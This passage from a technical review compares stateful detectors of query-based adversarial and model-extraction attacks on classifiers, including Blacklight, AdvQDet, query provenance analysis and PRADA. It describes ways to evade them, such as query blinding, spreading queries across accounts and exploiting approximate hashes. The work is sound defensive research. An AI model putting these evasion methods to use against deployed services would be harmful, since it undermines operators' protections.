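An attacker can also avoid bans by switching accounts after every 50 queries. The boundary attack would then need about 295 accounts, almost the same number as before. The defence therefore costs an attacker about the price of the accounts, and it only slows down an attacker who can create them for free.

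Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, removed this dependence by comparing each query with those of all users. That means searching a much larger store. They found that comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes, so they replaced each picture with a fingerprint:

1. Group the pixel values into bands 50 wide, on the scale of 0 to 255. Most very small changes disappear at this point.
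2. Write the values in one long line and take every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for larger pictures. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Combine each run with a secret random value and put it through a one-way hash function, which returns a number that looks random and can't be turned back into pixels.
4. Sort these numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint.

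Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes only about 0.33 numbers in the fingerprint. Unrelated pictures share few or no fingerprint numbers. The secret value prevents an attacker who knows the design from predicting which runs will be in the fingerprint.

Blacklight mainly reduces search time, because the computer can look up each of the 50 numbers directly instead of going through every stored picture. A search among 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grew as the store filled up, whereas the 2019 detector's search time grew in proportion to the number of stored queries. Each Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes (50 numbers of 32 bytes each), about three times the size of one of Chen's embeddings, but a million queries still need only about 1.6 gigabytes. The operator can empty the store every day or two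 and choose a new secret value.

Blacklight rejects each flagged query and leaves the account open. If it flags a harmless customer's query by mistake, the customer loses only one answer. But rejecting individual queries works only if the detector catches most of an attack's queries, because the attacker learns something from every one that gets through.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. For four of the attacks, it flagged at least 95 percent of the queries and detected the attack within seven queries. It was weaker against the boundary attack, flagging 62 to 95 percent of the queries and taking 19 to 48 queries to detect the attack. It flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary test images.

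They also compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. Attackers who kept going after each flag succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time against the older detector, which flagged only 1.0 to 1.8 percent of their queries. These rates are low mostly because that detector clears its store after each flag, so it can't flag more than one query in 51, or 2 percent. Chen and colleagues relied on bans and never expected to block every query. But if accounts are free, a ban achieves little, and Blacklight is clearly the better design.

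### Better features

Later detectors mostly keep the shared store and change how they compare queries. PIHA, from 2023, blurs the picture slightly, then records whether the pixels around each point are brighter or darker than that point. It hashes these patterns instead of the raw pixel values. Brightening the whole picture slightly changes every pixel but leaves most of the patterns the same.

In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to a neural encoder, using CLIP's image encoder and training 20 additional input vectors for it on ImageNet. The training makes the embeddings of two altered copies of the same picture more similar, including copies altered by an attack on the encoder itself. The detector flags a query if its embedding's cosine similarity to any stored embedding exceeds 0.95 for small pictures or 0.9 for larger ones.

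The operator then returns the label the model gave the earlier, similar image. An attacker testing a tiny change learns nothing new from this, and a harmless customer who sends the same image twice still gets a sensible label.

Wang and colleagues tested three detectors with seven attacks on five datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, traffic signs, flowers and pets. Within five queries, AdvQDet detected 99 percent of the attacks, Blacklight 50 percent and PIHA 39 percent. No attack succeeded against AdvQDet. On average, 1 percent succeeded against Blacklight and 5 percent against PIHA.

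The large difference at five queries can exaggerate AdvQDet's practical advantage. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected no runs of HopSkipJump, an improved boundary attack, within five queries, but it detected them after about seven on average, and the attack needed 265 to succeed on an undefended model. The difference matters more for the original boundary attack on ImageNet. AdvQDet detected that attack at the third query, while Blacklight took 238 queries on average and 4 percent of the attacks succeeded against it. Wang and colleagues ran the older detectors with their published settings instead of setting all three to the same false positive rate, so some of AdvQDet's advantage could come from a stricter threshold.

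AdvQDet also needs more computing. Storing the embeddings of 100 queries from each of one million users would take about 191 gigabytes. Comparing a query with one million embeddings took 8.3 milliseconds on a graphics card, so comparing it with all 100 million would take most of a second. Wang and colleagues suggest approximate search methods to reduce this time.

### Looking at the whole series

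A detector that checks each match against a threshold can miss an attack whose queries are all moderately similar. Suppose it flags a query that shares more than half of its fingerprint with an earlier one, and an attacker sends 20 queries that each share 40 percent of their fingerprint with the one before. The detector would flag none of them, even though such a long chain rarely occurs by chance.

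*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for such chains. It extracts features with PIHA's method and links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a minimum chosen using ordinary queries. Linked queries form a graph, and the score of a connected group is the sum of the similarities along its links. The 20 queries in the example would score $19 \times 0.4 = 7.6$. Two harmless pictures that are 60 percent similar would score only 0.6, although a simple similarity threshold would flag them.

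A statistical test for outliers then picks out groups with unusually high scores. A neural network checks the shape of these groups, because an attack tends to cluster queries around one image, then step to another image and cluster there. Harmless queries form more random shapes. The system keeps the most suspicious groups in memory, moves the others to disk and starts again every 24 hours.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this system with Blacklight and PIHA using six attacks that were not adapted to any detector. The table averages their results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of celebrity portraits. It leaves out their tests on handwritten digits, which did not include PIHA.

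| | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attack queries flagged | 67% | 77% | 96% |
| Share of harmless queries flagged | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Average queries before the first flag | 5.4 | 5.0 | 20.1 |

On the digits, Blacklight flagged 13 percent of harmless queries in the boundary attack test and almost none in the other tests, so including the digits in an average would make Blacklight look much worse.

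The overall results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On ImageNet, Blacklight and PIHA detected at least 90 percent of the queries from four of the six attacks, but only 5 and 6 percent of those from SurFree, which is designed to use few queries. Query provenance analysis detected 99 percent of SurFree's queries. Blacklight detected only 3 percent of the boundary attack's queries on ImageNet, whereas Blacklight's inventors had reported 95 percent. They had tested a version that aims for a particular wrong label and starts from a picture with that label. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a version that accepts any wrong label, which may explain part of the difference.

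Waiting for about 20 queries is usually safe, because most of these attacks need hundreds or thousands. But in Wang's tests, Square Attack needed only 17 on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model. Query provenance analysis might often detect such a fast attack too late. The 2019 detector almost certainly would, because it can't flag anything before the 51st query.

### Malware

Similarity between queries is a less useful signal for malware classifiers. Their input is typically a list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions a program calls, which permissions it requests and which network addresses it contacts. An attacker can't change one of these features slightly, and the altered program still has to do its harm. Attackers therefore often add pieces of harmless software until the classifier labels the result harmless.

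Rashid and Such tested several earlier stateful detectors on this task and found them much less effective than on images. Their own system, MalProtect, measures the distance between queries, the features they share, and how badly an autoencoder reconstructs each query. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and restore its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual input. Each of these indicators gives a score from 0 to 1, and another model uses all the scores to predict whether an attack is in progress. The query history covers all users, and when it is full the system drops the oldest queries instead of clearing everything.

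MalProtect reduced the rate at which malware evaded Android and Windows classifiers by more than 80 percent. That figure measures successful attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the shares of flagged queries in the image studies. The result suggests that detectors for other kinds of data need their own signals.

### Harmless series

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, 100 of which belong to attacks. A detector that catches 96 percent of attack queries and flags 0.04 percent of harmless ones would flag 96 attack queries and about 400 harmless ones, so about four out of five flags would be mistakes. Rejecting a query on that evidence may be acceptable, but banning the user would be hard to defend.

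The false-alarm rate for real customers may also be higher than the measured rates. Chen and colleagues calibrated their detector on unrelated pictures in random order, and the tests of Blacklight also used ordinary collections of images. But people photograph the same object several times, and a security camera may send almost the same picture every second. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that the 2019 detector and Blacklight may flag such a camera. Averaging over 50 neighbours spares a customer who sends a few duplicates, but it doesn't help with the camera.

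Returning an earlier answer is milder than rejecting the query, but it could be worse for the camera's owner. If someone walks into an otherwise unchanged scene, the new picture may be so similar to the previous one that the system returns the label for the empty room.

Boundary Detection, another method the 2026 study describes, uses the classifier's confidence. It flags accounts that send many queries near the border between two labels, where the two most likely labels have almost the same probability, because an attacker's queries tend to lie there. It would probably not flag a camera that sends clear pictures of a car park, however similar the pictures were. But by the time an attacker's queries are close to the border, the attack may be close to succeeding.

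### Attacks without a series

Detectors that only look for similar queries miss transfer attacks, which don't need to search for an adversarial input by querying the target model. MalProtect gives some protection against transferred malware, probably because it also looks for queries that are unusual in other ways.

An attacker who doesn't care which image the model gets wrong may not need to search for an adversarial input. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92 percent accurate, so someone sending it random test pictures could expect an error after about 13 attempts. Those pictures would be no more similar to one another than an ordinary customer's.

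To defend against transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images made for several other models. They then attacked the classifier with images made for a model not used in the training. Images from one attack fooled an ordinary classifier 73.8 percent of the time and the hardened one 14.4 percent of the time. The hardened classifier already got 14.6 percent of unaltered images wrong, so this attack caused hardly any additional errors. However, the ordinary classifier got only 7.8 percent of unaltered images wrong, so adding this protection loses some of the clean accuracy that monitoring alone preserves.

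## Whether query monitoring holds when the attacker knows of it

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that took no account of the detector. The argument that monitoring will also stop an attacker who knows about it has five premises:

1. Finding an adversarial input takes many queries.
2. Those queries resemble one another.
3. Harmless queries seldom do.
4. The operator can link an attacker's queries, even if they come from several accounts or on different days.
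5. The detector's responses don't reveal its rule.

How alike the harmless queries are depends on the customers. The attacker can try to undermine everything else on the list.

### How many queries an attack needs

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on undefended classifiers of photographs. The average number of queries ranged from 167 to 15,425, depending on the attack and the pictures. But these attacks used their default settings, and better settings can lower the number a lot. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tuned two attacks on CIFAR-10 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. With default settings, a guided random search called BAGS succeeded 5 percent of the time within 5,000 queries. After tuning it always succeeded. (They counted any Euclidean change below 3 as a success, which is six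 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.)

Even an attack tuned to evade monitoring has to learn from the model's answers, and each label from a ten-class model provides at most 3.3 bits of information. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for attacks that search by querying, but it fails for transfer attacks.

### The first adaptive test

Chen and colleagues attacked their own 2019 detector with a method they called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query to look unlike earlier ones, but in such a way that the classifier's answer still gives information about the original image. They disguised queries with ordinary image changes and with a neural network trained for the purpose. They also tried attacking a local copy of the model, which they trained on the model's answers to images close to a single image.

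| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, no disguise | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| NES, best ordinary image change | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, trained disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary attack, no disguise | 100% | 14,700 | 288 |
| Boundary attack, trained disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Local copy of the model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector held up in the sense its inventors intended. The attacker loses an account with each detection, and the best attack still needed about 97 accounts for one image. Ordinary image changes did not hide the attack from the detector. There were 264 detections in 13,500 queries, or about one in 51, which is the highest rate this detector can produce. The attack with such a change set off fewer detections only because it used fewer queries. The trained disguise partly hid the attack, with one detection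 in 138 queries.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time or money an attacker with a single account would need to avoid detection entirely, assuming the attacker somehow knew when the next flag was due. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for the store to empty 97 times, which takes more than a year. If the operator instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with harmless pictures. This would have cost about $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices, compared with $20 for the same attack on an unmonitored service.

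All this assumed the attacker had no copy of the similarity encoder. Chen and colleagues suggested that an attacker might do better by training the disguise against a substitute encoder. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues later raised attack success against four detectors from almost 0 to almost 100 percent by adapting existing attacks to the detectors' responses.

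### Why a similarity threshold leaves a gap

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by several members of the same team, explains the underlying difficulty. A detector has to treat harmless pictures as different from one another, so its distance threshold can't be too large, and an attacker whose queries are farther apart than the threshold avoids detection.

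In their model, the attacker sends an image $x$ and then $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ in each pixel value. The detector flags the second query if its features $E(x+\delta)$ lie within a distance $\tau$ of $E(x)$. The theory assumes that the feature extractor roughly preserves distances, so that for any two images

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \|E(x_1)-E(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

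The bound on detection then takes three steps:

1. The detector can flag an attack query only if $\|\delta\| \le \tau/K_L$, because a larger change moves the features by more than $\tau$.
2. It flags every pair of harmless images closer together than $\tau/K_U$. A limit on the false positive rate $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ therefore limits $\tau$.
3. If harmless images are a distance $M$ apart on average, at most a share $M/a$ of pairs can be farther apart than $a$. The threshold therefore can't exceed $K_U M/(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$.

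Together these give an upper limit on the detection rate:

$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \;\le\; P\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right).$$

The limit falls if the attacker spreads the queries more widely, or if the operator tolerates fewer false positives. It rises if harmless images are farther apart.

The numerical limit is not very informative, though. The pairs of CIFAR-10 images that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used were 20 apart on average, and $\delta$ has a typical length of $\beta\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\beta$. With $K_U = K_L$, the formula therefore allows almost perfect detection until $\beta$ reaches about 0.36, which is enough noise to obscure the image when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The limit is loose because it uses the average distance between harmless images, whereas false positives come from the few pairs that are unusually close.

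Chen and colleagues measured a more realistic threshold of 5.07 when they compared pixels directly and allowed 0.1 percent false positives. Noise of about 0.09 per pixel value (23 levels out of 255) would be enough to exceed it, though this estimate is rough because they averaged over 50 neighbours.

Spreading the queries out also weakens the attack. Hooda and colleagues found that following the attack's estimated gradient raised the classifier's loss less when $\beta$ was larger. They also give a theorem for this, but as printed it fails for very small $\beta$, so their measurements are better evidence. In the 2019 test, Gaussian noise failed completely as a disguise.

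But an attacker could change an image's brightness instead of adding Gaussian noise. In that test, a brightness change of the same overall size worked 55 percent of the time, presumably because brightness has little effect on a classifier's output. The theory doesn't account for an attacker's ability to choose changes that have little effect on the output.

It also leaves out the effect of a good encoder, which places a brightened picture close to the original even though every pixel has changed. This makes $K_L$ very small and the limit on detection looser still, so the defender has room to improve. Against the more strongly disguised attacks, Chen and colleagues' encoder produced four to eight times as many detections as comparing pixels did.

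The false positive rate in the theory applies to one pair of images, but with a shared store, each new query is compared with every stored query. Suppose two harmless images match once in a million comparisons and the store holds a million queries. If the matches were independent, a new harmless query would have a 63 percent chance of matching at least one. To reduce this to 0.1 percent, the operator would need a threshold at which only about one harmless pair in a billion matches. Pooling all users' queries therefore requires a stricter threshold, though it makes it harder for attackers to avoid detection by spreading their queries across many accounts.

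### Ten attack queries in ten million

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, 10 of them hostile, and its detector flags every hostile query and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it produces 10 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about 999 of every 1,000 flags are false. Raising the detection rate can't reduce that share, because the detector already catches every hostile query.

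The operator could wait for several flags before acting against a user. Suppose 100,000 customers send 100 harmless queries each, and one account sends the 10 hostile ones. If each harmless query independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged, the number of flags per customer follows a binomial distribution. The table compares that case with one in which the same total of 10,000 false flags comes entirely from 100 customers with security cameras, whose pictures nearly all match.

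| Flags needed before the operator acts | Harmless customers affected per day, independent flags | Harmless customers affected per day, camera owners only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,500 | 100 |
| 3 | 15 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.007 (one every five months) | 100 |

When flags are independent, a five-flag rule catches the attacker, who has ten flags, and almost never affects anyone else. In the camera case the rule does not help, even though the overall false positive rate is still 0.1 percent. Real false flags are probably much closer to the camera case than to independence, because whatever makes one customer's pictures resemble each other today will still be there tomorrow.

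The rule also assumes that the hostile queries share an account. If the attacker spreads them over ten accounts, each account gets one flag and the rule suspends nobody. An operator can avoid this by counting flags per group of similar queries instead of per user, as query provenance analysis does in effect, but camera pictures also form such groups.

### Camera pictures as the hard case

Lee, Fang and Chang tested this directly in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, published in June 2026. They sent detectors four kinds of query series, with 100 series of each kind and 50 queries per series. The table shows how many series the detectors flagged, first with the settings for CIFAR-10 and then with the settings for ImageNet.

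| Series | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Successive camera pictures | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Blacklight flagged nearly every camera. Retuning it to leave the cameras alone made it miss about half of the attacks, which is the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe. (The paper gives Blacklight's overall accuracy in this test as 26 and 28 percent, but the counts in the table work out at 51 and 53 percent.)

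### A second test, on the order of the scores

The two-phase detector in the last column was designed to avoid that trade-off by checking more than similarity. Its first phase groups similar queries, using a loose threshold. Once a group has 15 members, the second phase examines how confident the classifier was, for each query, in the label it assigned to the group's first query. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this score tends to drift as the attack proceeds. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of harmless pictures to vary without such a pattern.

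They check this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time. For $n$ scores it computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k},$$

where $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ queries apart and $h$ is the largest gap considered. With 15 scores and $h=1$, a correlation of 0.6 gives $Q = 6.6$. Unrelated scores would produce a value that high only about 1 percent of the time, below the detector's cut-off of 2.5 percent, so the detector would flag the group. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7, which is unremarkable.

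The first phase also contains hidden randomness. Lee and colleagues point out that most detectors compute a quick approximation $\tilde D$ of the distance $D$ they are meant to measure. An attacker can look for two queries that are close in reality but far apart by the approximation, so that

$$D(x,x') \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \tilde D(x,x') \ge \delta$$

with $\delta$ much larger than $\varepsilon$. They built a cheap attack of this type that evaded Blacklight despite its secret hash value. Their own detector shifts the pixel values by a secret random amount before rounding them, rounds some of them up at random, and compares randomly chosen parts of the picture. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker may know the whole design except the random numbers.

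### Is a false positive rate of 0.06 usable?

In their main test, Lee and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary pictures and camera pictures. They report detection rates of up to 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06. The 0.06 is an average over five attacks on ImageNet, and the highest single result was 0.09. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.00.

The paper defines the false positive rate in two ways, so it isn't clear what the 0.06 is a share of. If the detector flags 6 percent of harmless queries, a service with 10 million queries a day would get 600,000 false flags. If instead 6 percent of the flagged queries were harmless, the result looks excellent only because attacks were so common in the test. As described, the mixture had about 1,000 hostile queries and 7,000 harmless ones. If the detector flagged all the hostile queries, about 64 false flags would make up 6 percent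 of the total flags. That is 0.9 percent of the harmless queries, or about 91,000 false flags a day at that service.

Neither figure would justify banning anyone. But the mixture contained an unusually large share of camera pictures, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower. An operator might also use the detector to choose which groups of queries to examine more closely.

The main test was also easy because Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera pictures. Shuffling removes the slow drift that a real camera's scores may show as the light changes or a car park fills up, and the second phase treats such drift as a sign of attack. The smaller test in the table used successive pictures and still flagged none, but zero flags in 100 series is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. During calibration, the chosen cut-off flagged 2 percent of harmless series, which suggests that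 about eight of the 400 noisy and camera series would be falsely flagged, yet none were. The first phase may have stopped many of these series from reaching the second.

No outside group appears to have tested the detector yet. In the only adaptive test, its inventors, Lee and colleagues, ran the attack of Feng and colleagues against the first phase alone, using 20 images from each dataset. The attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries. Their version of it was probably weak on CIFAR-10, because it also never succeeded against Blacklight there, while Tsingenopoulos and colleagues got the attack to succeed 50 percent of the time with a tenth of the queries. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues' version beat Blacklight on 35 or 55 percent of images, depending on the underlying attack, so its failure against the new detector on that dataset is stronger evidence for the detector.

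A version of the first phase with ordinary rounding also stopped every attack, so the test gives no evidence that the hidden randomness helped. Both versions used wider rounding bands than Blacklight, which alone may explain the result. No one tested an attacker who tries to hide the correlation over time.

### Other replies from defenders

Query provenance analysis, which scores whole chains of similar queries, did much better than single-match detectors against the attack of Feng and colleagues. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the attack's average success rate was 77.63 percent against Blacklight, 87.72 percent against PIHA and 4.08 percent against their own system.

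However, that attack was designed to get past a threshold on single matches, so an attack designed against the chain score would be a harder test. The system's neural network had also trained on examples of all six underlying attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues admit that the system's daily reset may let a slow attack escape detection.

Adaptive attacks had broken the earlier defences, so Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) proposed in *Mind the Gap* to look for a pattern in how an attacker changes one query into the next, instead of in the queries themselves.

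### What the responses give away

A detector that rejects suspicious queries shows the attacker which side of the threshold each query fell on, whereas one that bans accounts reveals less. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits about their secret encoder from each account, using 68 queries on average. If the operator delays every ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the limit falls to 4.4 bits, because a user who sends no more than about a million queries can be banned at only 21 different points. However, the delay may halve the number of accounts an ordinary attack needs. Chen and colleagues expected that learning the encoder would take thousands of accounts with or without the delay.

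A defence can also hide its suspicion by giving a false answer. The one built by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues returns the second most likely label when it flags a possible attack. This deprives the attacker of a clear signal, but a harmless customer who triggers the defence gets a wrong label without knowing it. This was rare in their tests, where accuracy on harmless CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 91.69 percent to 91.37 percent at worst. However, those pictures were unrelated to each other, unlike frames from a camera.

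Hiding rejections from the attacker isn't enough to stop these attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran Blacklight without its rejection signal, so their tuned attacks could learn only from the labels. The attacks still succeeded 98 percent of the time with BAGS and 78 percent with HopSkipJump. An attacker can see whether the search is making progress, which by itself reveals something about the detector.

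### Testing while both sides adapt

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that the usual adaptive test is still incomplete. The tester designs an attack for a particular defence, picks its settings by hand and reports one success rate. A real attacker would keep adjusting the settings in response to what the service returns, and a real operator could adjust the defence too. They therefore treat the contest as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If either side's behaviour never changes, the other can learn the best response to it.

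In theory, such a game also has strategies that can stay fixed, because no opponent can exploit them any further. Nobody knows how to compute these strategies for a real service, so letting each side learn against the other is a reasonable substitute. The table gives the rates at which attacks succeed within 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
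|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No monitoring | 5% | 100% |
| Default settings | Fixed threshold | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed threshold | 93% | 85% |
| Default settings | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the defender | 0% | 1% |

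Depending on the row, this kind of monitoring stops 93 percent, 15 percent or all of HopSkipJump attacks. Testing against an attack's default settings reveals almost nothing about how well a fixed detector works. If the operator would respond to an attack, a test against an attacker who learns may underestimate how well monitoring works.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that their defence keeps attack success between 1 and 36 percent in the worst case, but that range covers only the runs in which both sides learned at the same time. On handwritten digits, a learning attacker reached 39 percent against the defence once it had stopped learning. The results also depend on how well each side trained, and the researchers tried at most 30 combinations of training settings per case. Only one attack took place at a time, and about half the queries were hostile, so the defender had far more hostile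 queries to learn from than it would if there were only ten in ten million.

An operator can train a defence only against attacks it has thought of. The researchers trained a defence against their own attack, then tested it against the HopSkipJump version of Feng and colleagues' attack, which succeeded 50 percent of the time. After they retrained the defence against that version, its success rate fell to 5 percent.

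## Detecting attempts to copy a model

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by sending it many inputs and training another model on those inputs and the answers. With language models, people usually call this distillation. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Someone trying to copy a model wants to know how it responds to the whole range of its inputs, so near-copies of one image, which similarity-based detectors look for, are of little use to them. Their queries tend to cover that range broadly and can look much like those of a customer with a large collection of photographs.

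### Why a copy matters for robustness

An attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to prepare transfer attacks, which similarity-based detectors miss. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries per image against Chen and colleagues' classifier. At that rate, an attacker with seven or more images would use fewer queries by first making a copy with 100,000 queries, provided that inputs prepared on the copy also fool the original.

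Adversarial inputs made using a copy often fool the original model too, even if the copy is poor. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an earlier attack whose developers aimed for copies with only about 80 percent accuracy and found that adversarial inputs still transferred with high probability. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, using between 100,000 and 111,000 queries for each copy. They started with ten real images per class and altered them to generate the rest. In the table, agreement is a score that weights every class equally, and the last column is the share of attempts in which the original gave the specific wrong label the attacker wanted.

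| Network | How the copier altered images | Agreement with the original | Attack success rate on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small steps (earlier method) | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits | Large steps | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs | Small steps (earlier method) | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Large steps | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs | Random colour changes | 62.5% | 27.5% |

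The copy of the traffic-sign model that agreed most closely with the original was the least useful for preparing attacks on it, so an owner can't judge the risk of such attacks by how closely a copy matches the original. However, the attacks could change pixels by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and attacks with smaller changes would probably transfer to the original less often.

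Training a model to resist adversarial inputs may also make it easier to copy. On three image datasets, *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) found that adversarially trained models might yield better copies from fewer queries than ordinary models do. The copies were also more robust than copies of ordinary models.

### PRADA

Juuti and colleagues also built a detector, PRADA, which examines the distances between a customer's queries. The distance between two random points in a bounded space nearly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and they expected distances between harmless queries to roughly follow one too. A copier who generates images by altering others in steps of a fixed size produces too many similar distances to fit the curve.

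PRADA keeps a separate record for each customer and handles a new query $x$ as follows:

1. Take the label $c$ that the model gives $x$, and measure the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest stored query with the same label:

$$d_{\min}(x) = \min_{y \in G_c} \|x-y\|_2.$$

2. Add this distance to a list $D$. Store $x$ in $G_c$ only if the distance is above a cut-off, which is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the queries already in $G_c$. This keeps the store small.
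3. Once $D$ has more than 100 distances, drop any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the remaining $n$:

$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^n a_i d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

4. Raise an alarm if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the mean distance, and the constants $a_i$ depend on where the sorted values of a normal sample are expected to lie. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well and lower when they don't. For five distances, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646. The distances 4.0, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0 give a $W$ of 0.999, while four distances of 1 and one of 6 give 0.55.

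The operator sets $\delta$ by observing harmless queries for a while and choosing the highest value that causes no false alarms. The next table shows how many queries each copier had sent when PRADA raised the alarm. The "line search" copier first sends random points, then looks for points near the border between two labels. The false positive rate is the share of blocks of 50 harmless queries that set off at least one alarm.

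| Network, $\delta$ | False positive rate | Line search | Small steps | Large steps | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the copier switched from real images to generated ones, which happened after 100 queries for digits and about 430 for traffic signs. For digits, this was too late to prevent a usable copy but early enough to prevent most transferred attacks. A copy trained on the 100 real images alone agreed with the original 82.9 percent of the time, but attacks developed on it succeeded against the original only 6.5 percent of the time.

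The 0.1 percent in the last row is the false alarm rate for each block of queries, not for each customer. A customer who sends 6,000 queries sends 120 such blocks, so if alarms were independent, about one such customer in nine would set off at least one. The figure also excludes a test on successive pictures of a road sign, like those a car might take as it approaches. PRADA raised many false alarms on those pictures at this threshold, much as Blacklight did with security cameras.

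Juuti and colleagues considered a copier who knows the rule and the threshold and sends extra, useless queries to make the distances look normally distributed. They calculated that this would take 4 to 11 times as many queries in total. That is a minimum, because they only chose suitable distances without producing images to match, and the simple methods they tried for producing such images all failed. But they acknowledge that a copier can avoid needing the extra queries by using several accounts. PRADA makes no decision about a customer until it has more than 100 distances, so about a thousand accounts could send 100,000 queries without being tested.

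### Copying with ordinary photographs

Knockoff Nets, a copying method from 2019, sends a model photographs from a public collection, rather than generated images, and trains the copy on the confidence scores the model returns. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to copy five classifiers, and the copies reached 75 to 97 percent of the originals' accuracy. The photographs aren't altered versions of one another, so the distances between them have no artificial pattern for PRADA to detect. Atli and colleagues, who include all four of PRADA's inventors, write that PRADA doesn't generalise to this attack. *D-ADD* (2025) also found PRADA insensitive to Knockoff Nets and unsuitable for detecting methods that copy a model without real data.

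To detect copying, Atli and colleagues trained a filter to judge whether each picture sent to a model belongs to the subject the model was built for. For classifiers of eye scans and traffic signs, it flagged 99 percent of the copier's pictures and passed 99 percent of harmless ones. Both figures were 96 percent for CIFAR-10 and 93 percent for bird species. For a classifier with 256 everyday categories, it flagged 63 percent of the copier's pictures and passed only 56 percent of harmless ones, so it was useless there. The filter keeps no history, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't help the copier. But even where it worked, it flagged 1 to 7 percent of harmless queries, at least ten times the rate that Chen and colleagues allowed.

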